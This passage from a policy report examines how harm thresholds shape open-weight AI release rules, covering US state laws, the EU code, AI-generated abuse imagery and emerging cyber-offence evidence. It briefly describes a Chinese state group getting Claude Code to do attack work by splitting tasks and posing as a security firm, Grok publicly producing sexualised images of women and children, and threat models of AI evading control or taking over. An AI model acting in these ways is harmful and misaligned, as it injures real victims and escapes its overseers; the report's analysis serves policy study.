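| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
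| Anthropic, February 2026 | 3 | – | 3 | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Meta, February 2025 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 3 | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Amazon, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| xAI, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – |

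## Must a harm threaten mass casualties to justify restricting open weights?

Developers' frameworks cover catastrophes and leave lesser harms to usage policies, which nobody can enforce once a model's weights are public. People who defend that choice usually rely on an argument about severity, though they seldom write it out in full:

1. People may normally publish software even if others can misuse it.
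2. Only a very large and irreversible harm overrides that freedom.
3. Biological weapons are the clearest example of a harm that large.
4. Biology therefore carries the case for restricting open weights.

The freedom to publish matters, but governments have overridden it to prevent harms much smaller than a pandemic. Whether biological risk stands out from other harms also depends on how large a harm must be to justify restricting open weights.

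### Metasploit and the encryption dispute

Metasploit is a free program that contains working code for breaking into computers through known flaws. Anyone has been able to download it since 2003, and criminals have used it, but the United States has never banned it. Security staff run it against their own systems to see what an attacker could do, and they can usually fix a known flaw by installing an update. Skilled attackers would have other tools if it disappeared.

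Those reasons concern how well people can defend themselves, not how small the harm is. A hospital may be able to patch its computers within days, but a country can't develop and distribute a new vaccine that fast. Metasploit is therefore a stronger argument for publishing a model that finds software flaws than for publishing one that helps people make a biological virus. Even for software it is only a partial argument, because a model might find flaws that no defender knows about yet.

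The history of encryption gives less support to the first premise. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Officials feared that hostile governments, criminals and terrorists would use it to hide their messages. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, gave away an encryption program called PGP. Copies soon reached other countries, and federal authorities investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish his own encryption code, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal court ruled that source code is speech. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption and American companies were complaining about lost business.

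People won the freedom to publish encryption software only after the government had restricted it for years over a danger it could not quantify. The controls also failed to stop the software from spreading, and critics of restrictions on weights expect those to fail in the same way. The comparison is limited because one programmer could write PGP, while training a leading AI model takes a large company. Withholding a model might keep an ability out of circulation for some months, which the encryption rules never did.

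The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a law from the same decade, is a counterexample to the second premise. It bans distributing tools made mainly to break the copy protection on films and other works. In 2000 a federal court ordered a hacker magazine to stop publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The harm at issue was illegal copying, which put nobody's life in danger.

That law doesn't restrict ordinary computers, though people also use them to copy films. This suggests a better version of the premise, that the more lawful uses a tool has, the greater the harm needed to justify restricting it. A leading language model has a great many lawful uses, so only a severe harm should justify withholding it. An app that only turns ordinary photographs into sexual images has hardly any, so to restrict it a government wouldn't need to show that it threatened mass casualties.

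### How large a harm must be in US state law

California's SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was formally called, the term covers:

- CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether the model carries them out or gives precise instructions;
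- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The definitions put no number on "mass casualties". They are also stricter for weapons than for cyberattacks in one respect, because a cyberattack can qualify through financial damage alone.

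An earlier draft of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final text instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Both are attempts at a marginal-risk test, but harm from a model that made public information much easier to use might have met the draft's definition and not the final one.

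In its findings, the legislature warned of "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", and then of weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities, but did not mention fraud, disinformation or abuse imagery. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers could still open-source a model after testing it for safety. But the tests had to account for modified copies, including copies without safeguards, which is much harder to do for an open model than for a closed one.

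Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned neither biological weapons nor open weights. The current risks he listed, which other bills that year addressed, were threats to democracy, misinformation and deepfakes, threats to online privacy and critical infrastructure, and disruption to jobs. He agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's threshold for model size, because covering only the largest and most expensive models might create a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He did not object to its threshold for the size of the harm.

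Exactly a year later California enacted a milder law, SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

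- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The findings mention hacking first, then biological attacks and loss of control.

New York began with a higher casualty threshold and a stricter rule. The first version of its RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage, through either a CBRN weapon or a crime committed by a model acting alone. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The sponsor's announcement, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate), presented the bill as protection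 against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm".

The final version of New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, uses California's definition. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law concentrates on transparency and reporting instead of restricting deployment. The amended bill's findings (New York State Senate, 2026) refer only to "catastrophic risks" and name no particular harm.

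Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to California's and New York's.

| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Ways a model can cause the harm | Can the harm stop a release? |
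|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable harms | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, first version (2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapons; autonomous crime | Yes |
| California SB 53 (2025), final RAISE Act (2026), Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattack or other serious crime; evading control | No |

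On the four-level scale, biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control all score 3 (blocking) in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. They score only 1 (named) in the three laws that states finally adopted, which require developers to publish and report on their safety practices but do not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

When a person uses a model as an adviser, which is the misuse people feared most from open weights in 2023, the adopted laws count only harm from CBRN weapons. The harm can count if a terrorist group uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent, but not if it uses the advice to attack a power grid, however great the damage. A cyberattack qualifies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so these laws might still cover an attacker who set a model running and left it alone. SB 1047, an earlier bill, would have covered precise instructions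 for attacking a power grid.

SB 53 also has an unusual baseline for marginal risk. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill was changed to exempt risks from information publicly available in substantially the same form. The enacted text adds that the public source must be something other than a foundation model. If an open-weight model already provides a dangerous recipe, the next developer cannot cite that model as evidence that its own adds no risk. NTIA, by contrast, counted a risk as marginal only if it went beyond what existing models had already made possible. California's rule keeps a series of small releases from gradually raising the baseline, but it can also count a risk that a new release barely changes.

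### The EU code's four risks

The European Union's list of systemic risks from AI sets no minimum number of deaths. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with EU law, and the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four such risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

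If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and reassess the model until the risk is acceptable. Biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and disinformation (which here includes manipulation) can therefore all delay a release, so each is at level 3.

The EU's list includes manipulation but the state laws do not, probably in part because the EU did not require 50 victims from a single incident. A campaign that slowly damages trust in elections could never meet that requirement. But the four risks on the EU's list don't include fraud or abuse imagery either, so a numerical threshold can't be the only reason official lists omit them.

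### A million deaths against fifty a year

A severity threshold ignores how likely a harm is, beyond requiring that the risk be "material" or "unreasonable". The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much that leaves out. Suppose that publishing a model's weights adds a small yearly chance, p, of a pandemic that kills a million people. The release also makes a common crime worse, and this leads to 50 additional deaths every year. The expected number of pandemic deaths per year is

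p × 1,000,000.

| Added yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected pandemic deaths per year | Additional deaths per year from the crime | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | The pandemic, by a factor of 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | The pandemic, by a factor of 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 | The crime, by a factor of 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50 | The crime, by a factor of 50 |

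The two harms are equal at a chance of 1 in 20,000. The pandemic is equally severe in every row, so a rule based only on severity would always rank it first.

Average deaths aren't the only consideration. At a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, there is a 99.8% chance that the pandemic won't happen over 20 years, while the crime will kill 1,000 people in that time. Someone might still give the pandemic extra weight, because a million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and could bring down governments. That view is defensible, but at a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, putting the pandemic first means treating each death in it as more than five times as bad as a death from the crime.

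The example also shows a problem with the second premise, which considers each harm separately. Suppose open release saves 120 lives a year through medical research, and the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 10,000. Neither the 100 expected deaths from the pandemic nor the 50 from the crime would outweigh that benefit alone, but the combined 150 would. A government that asked only whether any single harm was large enough would permit a release expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

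### If nobody knows the probability

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows which row of the table is right, and that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can't settle it. On this view, the severity argument relies on a frightening estimate of harm whose probability is unknown.

Its defenders can answer that not knowing the probability is no reason to pick the lowest one. If all four probabilities in the table seem equally plausible, the expected number of pandemic deaths is their average, about 278 a year, which is more than five times the toll of the crime. Uncertainty about the probabilities therefore tends to increase the weight given to the more severe harm.

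But almost all of that average comes from the top row. The other three rows average 37 deaths a year, which makes the crime the larger harm again. The two sides could narrow their disagreement considerably by asking whether a chance as high as 1 in 1,000 is credible, while evidence that distinguished 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 would hardly help.

The severity of a possible harm isn't enough to justify a restriction without considering its probability, because almost any contribution to virology, including a textbook, adds some tiny chance of a catastrophe. State legislators recognised this when they required a "foreseeable and material" risk. They did not say how probable a material risk has to be, so regulators and courts would have to decide.

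### Does a threshold select biology by construction?

Another objection is that biology comes first only because advocates set a threshold that few other harms can meet. This is true of some thresholds. If a harm has to kill a million people, only pandemics, nuclear war and perhaps loss of control could qualify. OpenAI's lower threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars still excludes most crime. At 50 deaths or serious injuries, though, a chemical attack or the failure of a hospital's computers might qualify, and so would many other disasters much smaller than a pandemic.

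Under a dollar threshold, cyberattacks have a stronger historical precedent than biological attacks. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, did about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, ten times the figure in SB 53. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, well short of the 50 in SB 53. Neither attack involved AI, so they are evidence of how large such harms can be, but not of how much a model would add.

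The state thresholds therefore favour biological and other CBRN weapons through their rule about human oversight, not through the amount of harm they require. Under that rule, an attack like NotPetya would count only if a model largely ran it alone. A legislator who wanted to treat CBRN weapons and cyberattacks equally could keep the billion-dollar figure and restore SB 1047's wording on precise instructions.

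Defenders of the severity argument might reply that money is the wrong measure, because companies rebuilt their systems after NotPetya but nobody can undo a death. That is a good reason to weigh deaths more heavily, and the state laws do so to some extent, since a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies about $20 million per person. But the laws don't require a harm to be irreversible, and such a requirement wouldn't apply only to biology. Stolen medical records and intimate photographs are also very hard to get back once people have copied them.

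These definitions are least likely to cover frequent harms. If scammers take $2,000 each from 600,000 people in separate frauds, the losses come to $1.2 billion, yet no single incident comes near the threshold. A sensible reason for the single-incident rule is that police and banks can deal with scams as they happen, and a government can respond when losses rise, whereas a pandemic might do most of its damage before anyone could adjust the rules. Other laws also cover the lesser harms. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

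This division of labour works less well for open weights, because a law against deception can punish a scammer who gets caught but cannot take back the model the scammer downloaded.

### Greenblatt's estimate

The severity argument also applies beyond biology. If harms are ranked by severity, loss of control should come first, because an AI system that escaped human control might kill far more people than a pandemic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, takes this possibility seriously, but it makes him less inclined to oppose open release.

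Greenblatt's estimate of around 100,000 deaths a year, mentioned earlier, is an estimate of marginal risk. It compares the open release of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons with a world in which nobody releases such models openly and closed ones have good safeguards. One reader calculated from the record since 1900 and today's population that epidemics and pandemics already kill an average of about 2.4 million people a year, so his figure would add about 4%.

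Greenblatt values the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. He would consider such releases harmful on balance if biology were the only catastrophic risk.

But he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, mainly through takeover. He thinks open weights reduce that danger because researchers outside the big companies can retrain the models and study their inner workings, and because the public sees sooner what AI can do. He guesses that these benefits outweigh the deaths from biological weapons.

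That guess is sensitive to very small effects. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so each year of open release would offset the loss of 100,000 lives if it cut the expected deaths by about one part in 16,000. An increase of the same size would double the toll, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also add to the danger by helping outsiders advance AI in general. His conclusion therefore depends on which of two unmeasured effects is larger, and someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has little reason to accept it.

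Greenblatt doesn't campaign for these releases either. He describes them as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He advises people whose main worry is AI takeover not to campaign against them, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would hurt those people politically. He would rather press companies to keep their safety promises, test their models properly, remove dangerous virology from the training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders.

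He would probably consider open release harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thinks open release would likely also be harmful for models that could greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons, though he is less sure of this.

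## Why has documented image abuse rarely decided whether weights are released?

Image abuse has rarely decided whether weights are released, mainly because the evidence came too late. Stability AI published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. A detailed study of how offenders used such models appeared ten months later, when nobody could withdraw the copies already downloaded. The harm is now well documented, but companies and legislators have mostly acted against the people and services that make the images.

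### What Stable Diffusion's makers said

In April 2022 OpenAI announced a similar generator, DALL·E 2, and offered it only through its own service. Stability AI first gave its model to just over a thousand researchers. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL·E 2 from making pictures of public figures, and that its planned public release was already controversial.

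Stability AI named no particular misuse in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and told users that the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software included a classifier that removed unwanted images, but users could easily adjust it, and anyone running the model at home could leave it out. Stability AI (2023) later told a US House subcommittee that it released its models openly "to promote access for all".

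In September 2022, Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat, urged the White House to act against open-weight releases, citing violent images and pornography that showed real people. Her appeal came almost a year before the Senate hearing on biological attacks.

The next month Stability AI held back version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. One of its executives wrote that regulators and the public wanted the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. That reason was general, but this may be the closest that image abuse has come to stopping a release. Version 1.5 came out anyway because Runway, a New York company that had helped to develop the model, also had the weights and published them.

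Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, told users that an open model could not contain both children and explicit material, because someone could combine the two. Users complained about the results, and two weeks later the company loosened the filter for version 2.1. Version 1.5, which Runway had published, stayed popular. One of the commitments in Stability AI's *Stable Safety* excludes that version because it covers only those "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

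Two larger companies did withhold image generators, though neither gave abuse imagery as its reason. Google kept its Imagen model from the public in 2022 after an audit of the training data found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, according to Fortune (2023). In June 2024 Meta published weights for Chameleon, a model that could take in text and images, but held back its ability to generate images, saying only that risks remained.

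### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained partly on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than 5 billion links to captioned images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material. Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, but also used software to find and classify similar pictures.

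404 Media reported that the search found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside specialists validated 1,008 of them. The researchers did not view the material. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they sent matches to the US clearing house for reports of such images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where possible.

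The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the dataset. The real number is probably far higher, because the team began only that September and examined a small part of the dataset, according to a Forbes article archived in the AI Incident Database.

The study is strong evidence that the dataset's makers and users had not checked it properly, but weaker evidence about what releasing the weights added. A generator that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography can combine them, so deleting every abuse image from the training data would not remove its ability to produce new ones. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child-protection group Thorn called version 1.5 "a uniquely high risk", citing both the abuse images in its training data and its ability to combine the other material.

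Stanford's report called for models built on version 1.5 to be withdrawn if they lacked proper safeguards. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline immediately and republished it in August 2024 with thousands of links removed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). Around the same time, about eight months after the report, Runway removed version 1.5 from its main host, Hugging Face. Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Other users uploaded their copies to the same site.

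### What the counts show

Thiel, with Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, had already studied how offenders used image generators. Their June 2023 report, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample from offender communities. The share had been rising since August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion came out. The three researchers expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

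The longest series of figures comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to view and assess abuse material.

| Period | What its analysts counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | AI images posted on one dark-web forum | 20,254 |
| The same month | Those that analysts judged illegal | 2,978 |
| 2024 | AI images and videos showing realistic abuse | About 7,000, worked out from the next year's rise |
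| 2025 | AI images and videos showing realistic abuse | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | AI still images that met the legal definition | 6,310 |

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites the charity's first figure, more than 20,000 suspected images. Analysts assessed only the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal, and judged that 2,978 were. That count is a minimum for that forum, but it is about a seventh of the number people usually quote.

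The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. The 26,385% rise reflects that low starting number, but the number of videos is still alarming. Analysts put 65% of them in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of illegal videos made without AI. Among the illegal AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex, 97% showed girls.

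AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse together rose by 14% in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Since nearly all the videos were new, the figures imply that still images fell by about a third. But there were 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

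These counts cover only what analysts found and checked, so they depend on where the analysts looked, and AI material is still a small proportion of the abuse imagery they handle. Even so, this evidence differs in kind from the evidence on biological weapons, because the analysts have thousands of illegal files, some showing children they recognise from earlier abuse. One survivor, whom the charity calls Olivia, is now in her twenties, and offenders have adapted image models to make new pictures of her as a child.

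### How much comes from open models

No source gives a reliable figure for the share of AI-generated child sexual abuse material made with open models. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, and Thorn reported in 2024 that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the most popular way to make this material in dark-web abuse communities. Both statements are based on what offenders discuss and exchange. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 small add-on models, including some for generating likenesses of known victims.

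This is good evidence of a preference, but dark-web forums may not be typical. Their members care a great deal about anonymity, and some forums ban people who try to use company-run services, because a company could identify them. Someone who makes a picture of a classmate may care much less about anonymity, so evidence from these forums would exaggerate the share of images made with open models. However, analysts often never see images made on private computers, which would lead them to understate that share. Files sometimes record which software made them, but users can delete that information.

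Apps that "undress" people in photographs make it even harder to attribute image abuse to open weights. Many run on open models, but their users only upload a picture to a website. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. Withholding the weights might once have made the apps harder to build, but an app can be shut down without recalling the model.

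The studies also share researchers. Portnoff worked on both Thorn's 2023 report with Stanford and the 2025 paper, and Thiel wrote or co-wrote both Stanford studies. Thorn itself sells software for detecting abuse images. Critics raised similar concerns about the biology papers of 2023. For image abuse, the charity's separate counts support the claim that the harm is real, but they don't support any particular figure for how much open weights contribute to it.

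### The Grok scandal

The best-known case of AI image abuse involved a closed service. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the women's own pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is not comparable with the 8,029 images and videos that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, recorded in all of 2025, because the campaign group extrapolated from a sample and counted pictures of children in swimwear, whereas the charity's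 analysts checked each file against the law.

Even a much lower estimate would weaken the case against open weights. Grok required no download or technical skill, and it gave users an audience for the images. If a company-run service lets anyone with an account commit the same abuse, open weights add less risk than they would if such services were well guarded.

But xAI could also change the service. It limited image generation on X to paying users on 9 January 2026, and within a week said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reporters could still get some such images afterwards, but nobody could have made even a partial fix to downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. Still, the scandal is good evidence against treating closed models as safe by default.

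Some offenders evidently ignored the advice to avoid company-run tools. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum where users said they had made them with Grok.

### Five explanations

The evidence on image abuse is better than the evidence on biology, so its small effect on release decisions needs explaining.

Model size partly explains why image abuse has rarely decided government policy on releasing weights, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 was far below NTIA's minimum size. But NTIA made an exception for small biological design tools. Size limits also cannot explain why developers kept publishing image generators, because they do not bind a company deciding whether to release its own model.

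A better explanation is that weights are already public. Kapoor and colleagues argued, in discussing intimate images, that safer new models would not affect the copies people already have. Stability AI decided to release its weights before there was much abuse to document. Once offenders had a working model, withholding the next one could only deny them its improvements.

That improvement can still matter. The Internet Watch Foundation recorded very few realistic AI-generated videos of abuse in 2024, and Chinese developers including Tencent and Alibaba published capable video generators between December 2024 and early 2025. The charity does not say which models produced the 3,443 videos it found in 2025, so the timing does not show that these releases caused the increase. But the developers could not have claimed that offenders already had good video tools. The charity also expects offenders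 to benefit as open models catch up with commercial ones. The argument that withholding weights is pointless is therefore much stronger for still images than for new kinds of output.

Instead of restricting the release of weights, legislators could use criminal law to punish people who make and share the material, order websites to remove it and ban tools built for it. Making a biological weapon is also a crime, though, so criminal law can't fully explain why the two harms are treated differently. Legislators seem readier to rely on punishment for a crime with many offenders and separate victims than for one that might kill thousands before anyone is arrested. If so, they underrate how hard it is to catch someone who works offline.

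The developers' frameworks cover only catastrophes, but this explains little, because the developers chose what to cover. They had one practical reason to leave out abuse imagery, because in many countries it is a crime to produce the images that would show whether a model fails a test. But just as biologists can use harmless stand-ins for a dangerous virus, developers of image models could test separately whether a model depicts children and whether it produces pornography, as Mostaque's remark implies. The law therefore only partly explains the omission.

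The last explanation, that victims' groups and researchers on catastrophe work separately, is partly right. Thorn wrote guidance with companies while ministers at Bletchley discussed biology and cyberattacks. But the two fields overlap more than this explanation implies. The UK's AI Security Institute works on both abuse imagery and dangerous capabilities, and six of the nine developers with frontier frameworks also signed Thorn's child safety commitments. Some writers worried about advanced AI have also used Stable Diffusion as a warning, because within four months it gave everyone an ability that OpenAI had offered only through its own service.

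### What companies and governments did instead

In July 2023 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network, began meeting leading AI companies to agree on ways to prevent abuse imagery, according to the two groups' *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*. In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI signed the resulting Safety by Design commitments. They promised to check training data for abuse material, and to release models only after training and evaluating them for child safety.

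The second promise applies to open weights as well as closed services, so a rule about release does cover abuse imagery. But it is voluntary and sets no threshold like the one OpenAI has for biology.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim can use the law without knowing which model made the image, and the law places no duty on whoever published the model.

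The UK came closer to regulating the models themselves. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image generator, and section 99 covers tools for making intimate images, according to Mondaq. The section 72 offence carries a maximum sentence of five years. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but many of its offences needed further regulations before they took effect, according to Datalaw.

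The British offence covers anything made or adapted for creating abuse images. Anyone who publishes the weights of such a model could go to prison, but the offence would not normally cover a general image generator that others later adapt. The government also moved to ease the legal obstacle to testing models for this ability by letting approved bodies do it.

From 2 December 2026, changes to the EU's AI Act will ban AI systems that generate child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images. A company selling an undressing app is an obvious target. The ban's effect on general open-weight image generators depends on how regulators treat a model that produces such images only after someone else adapts it. Separate criminal rules, which would cover people who make or fine-tune models for abuse, were still under negotiation in March 2026.

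Liability could eventually matter more than any of these measures. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) opens with a hypothetical case in which a researcher who published a model is arrested on a charge of facilitating abuse material made by its users. If courts accepted such charges, developers would have to consider abuse imagery before every release, even if their frameworks didn't cover it.

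### Is the priority on catastrophe a mistake?

Critics have argued since early 2023 that attention to hypothetical disasters lets companies avoid responsibility for present harm. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made this case in a reply to a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and listed the spread of synthetic media among the harms that already existed. Applied to open weights, their argument would count against a rule that can stop a release over a disaster that hasn't happened but not over thousands of abuse images, because such a rule puts hypothetical harm ahead of actual harm.

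Public opinion gives the critics some support. In a poll for the Internet Watch Foundation, 82% of British adults thought the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The charity campaigns for such rules, and respondents did not have to choose between this and preventing a pandemic.

Those who put catastrophe first can answer that attention to it need not come at the expense of other harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that reading about existential risks from AI did not reduce concern about its immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public but weak evidence about a company's safety team, which has limited staff and may have to choose which harms to work on.

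A better reply is that the two harms call for different remedies. Blocking the next large language model would not help Olivia, but removing adapted models from websites and prosecuting their makers might. On this view, a framework can reasonably leave abuse imagery to other rules if those rules exist and work. That condition is the weak point, because for much of the period the other rules were voluntary or aimed at individual offenders, while developers went on publishing image and video models.

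The reply also works less well for video than for still images, since each new open generator could make the abuse more realistic.

### Image abuse on the four-level scale

No entry reaches level 4 (decisive), because no developer publicly gave abuse imagery as its reason for withholding or delaying weights. Stability AI's delay of version 1.5 would score a 4 if "illegal and harmful uses" counted as naming this harm. Version 2.0 scores only 1 because Mostaque's concern changed what the model learned but not whether people could download it. Grok is missing from the table because xAI had not published the weights of its image generator. A dash means nobody tied the decision or law to abuse imagery from open weights.

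| Decision or document | Level for abuse imagery | Reason given or effect on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first release (August 2022) | – | Use was the user's responsibility |
| Imagen, withheld (2022) | – | Pornography, slurs and stereotypes in the training data |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, delayed (October 2022) | – | Illegal and harmful uses in general |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 (November 2022) | 1 | Filtered training data, open release |
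| Stanford studies (2023) | 2 | Call to withdraw unsafe models based on version 1.5 |
| Internet Watch Foundation reports (2023 to 2026) | 2 | Counts of illegal material and calls for safer design |
| Safety by Design commitments (April 2024) | 3 | Child-safety evaluation before release, with no set threshold |
| Chameleon's image generation, withheld (June 2024) | – | Unspecified risks |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed from its main host (August 2024) | – | Retirement of old research models |
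| Take It Down Act (2025) | – | Duties on people who publish images and on platforms |
| UK Crime and Policing Act (2026) | 3 | Ban on supplying models made or adapted for abuse |
| EU ban (from December 2026) | 3 | Ban on covered systems; reach over general open models unsettled |

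## Has cyber offence overtaken biology since 2025?

Cyber offence has overtaken biology in two respects since 2025. There is now much better evidence that models can do serious harm by hacking, and in August 2026 a developer delayed the release of a model's weights because of this risk. The worst case for biology is still more severe than the worst case for cyber offence. Most of the new evidence comes from closed models, so its relevance to open weights depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones.

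### What closed models did

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

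In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

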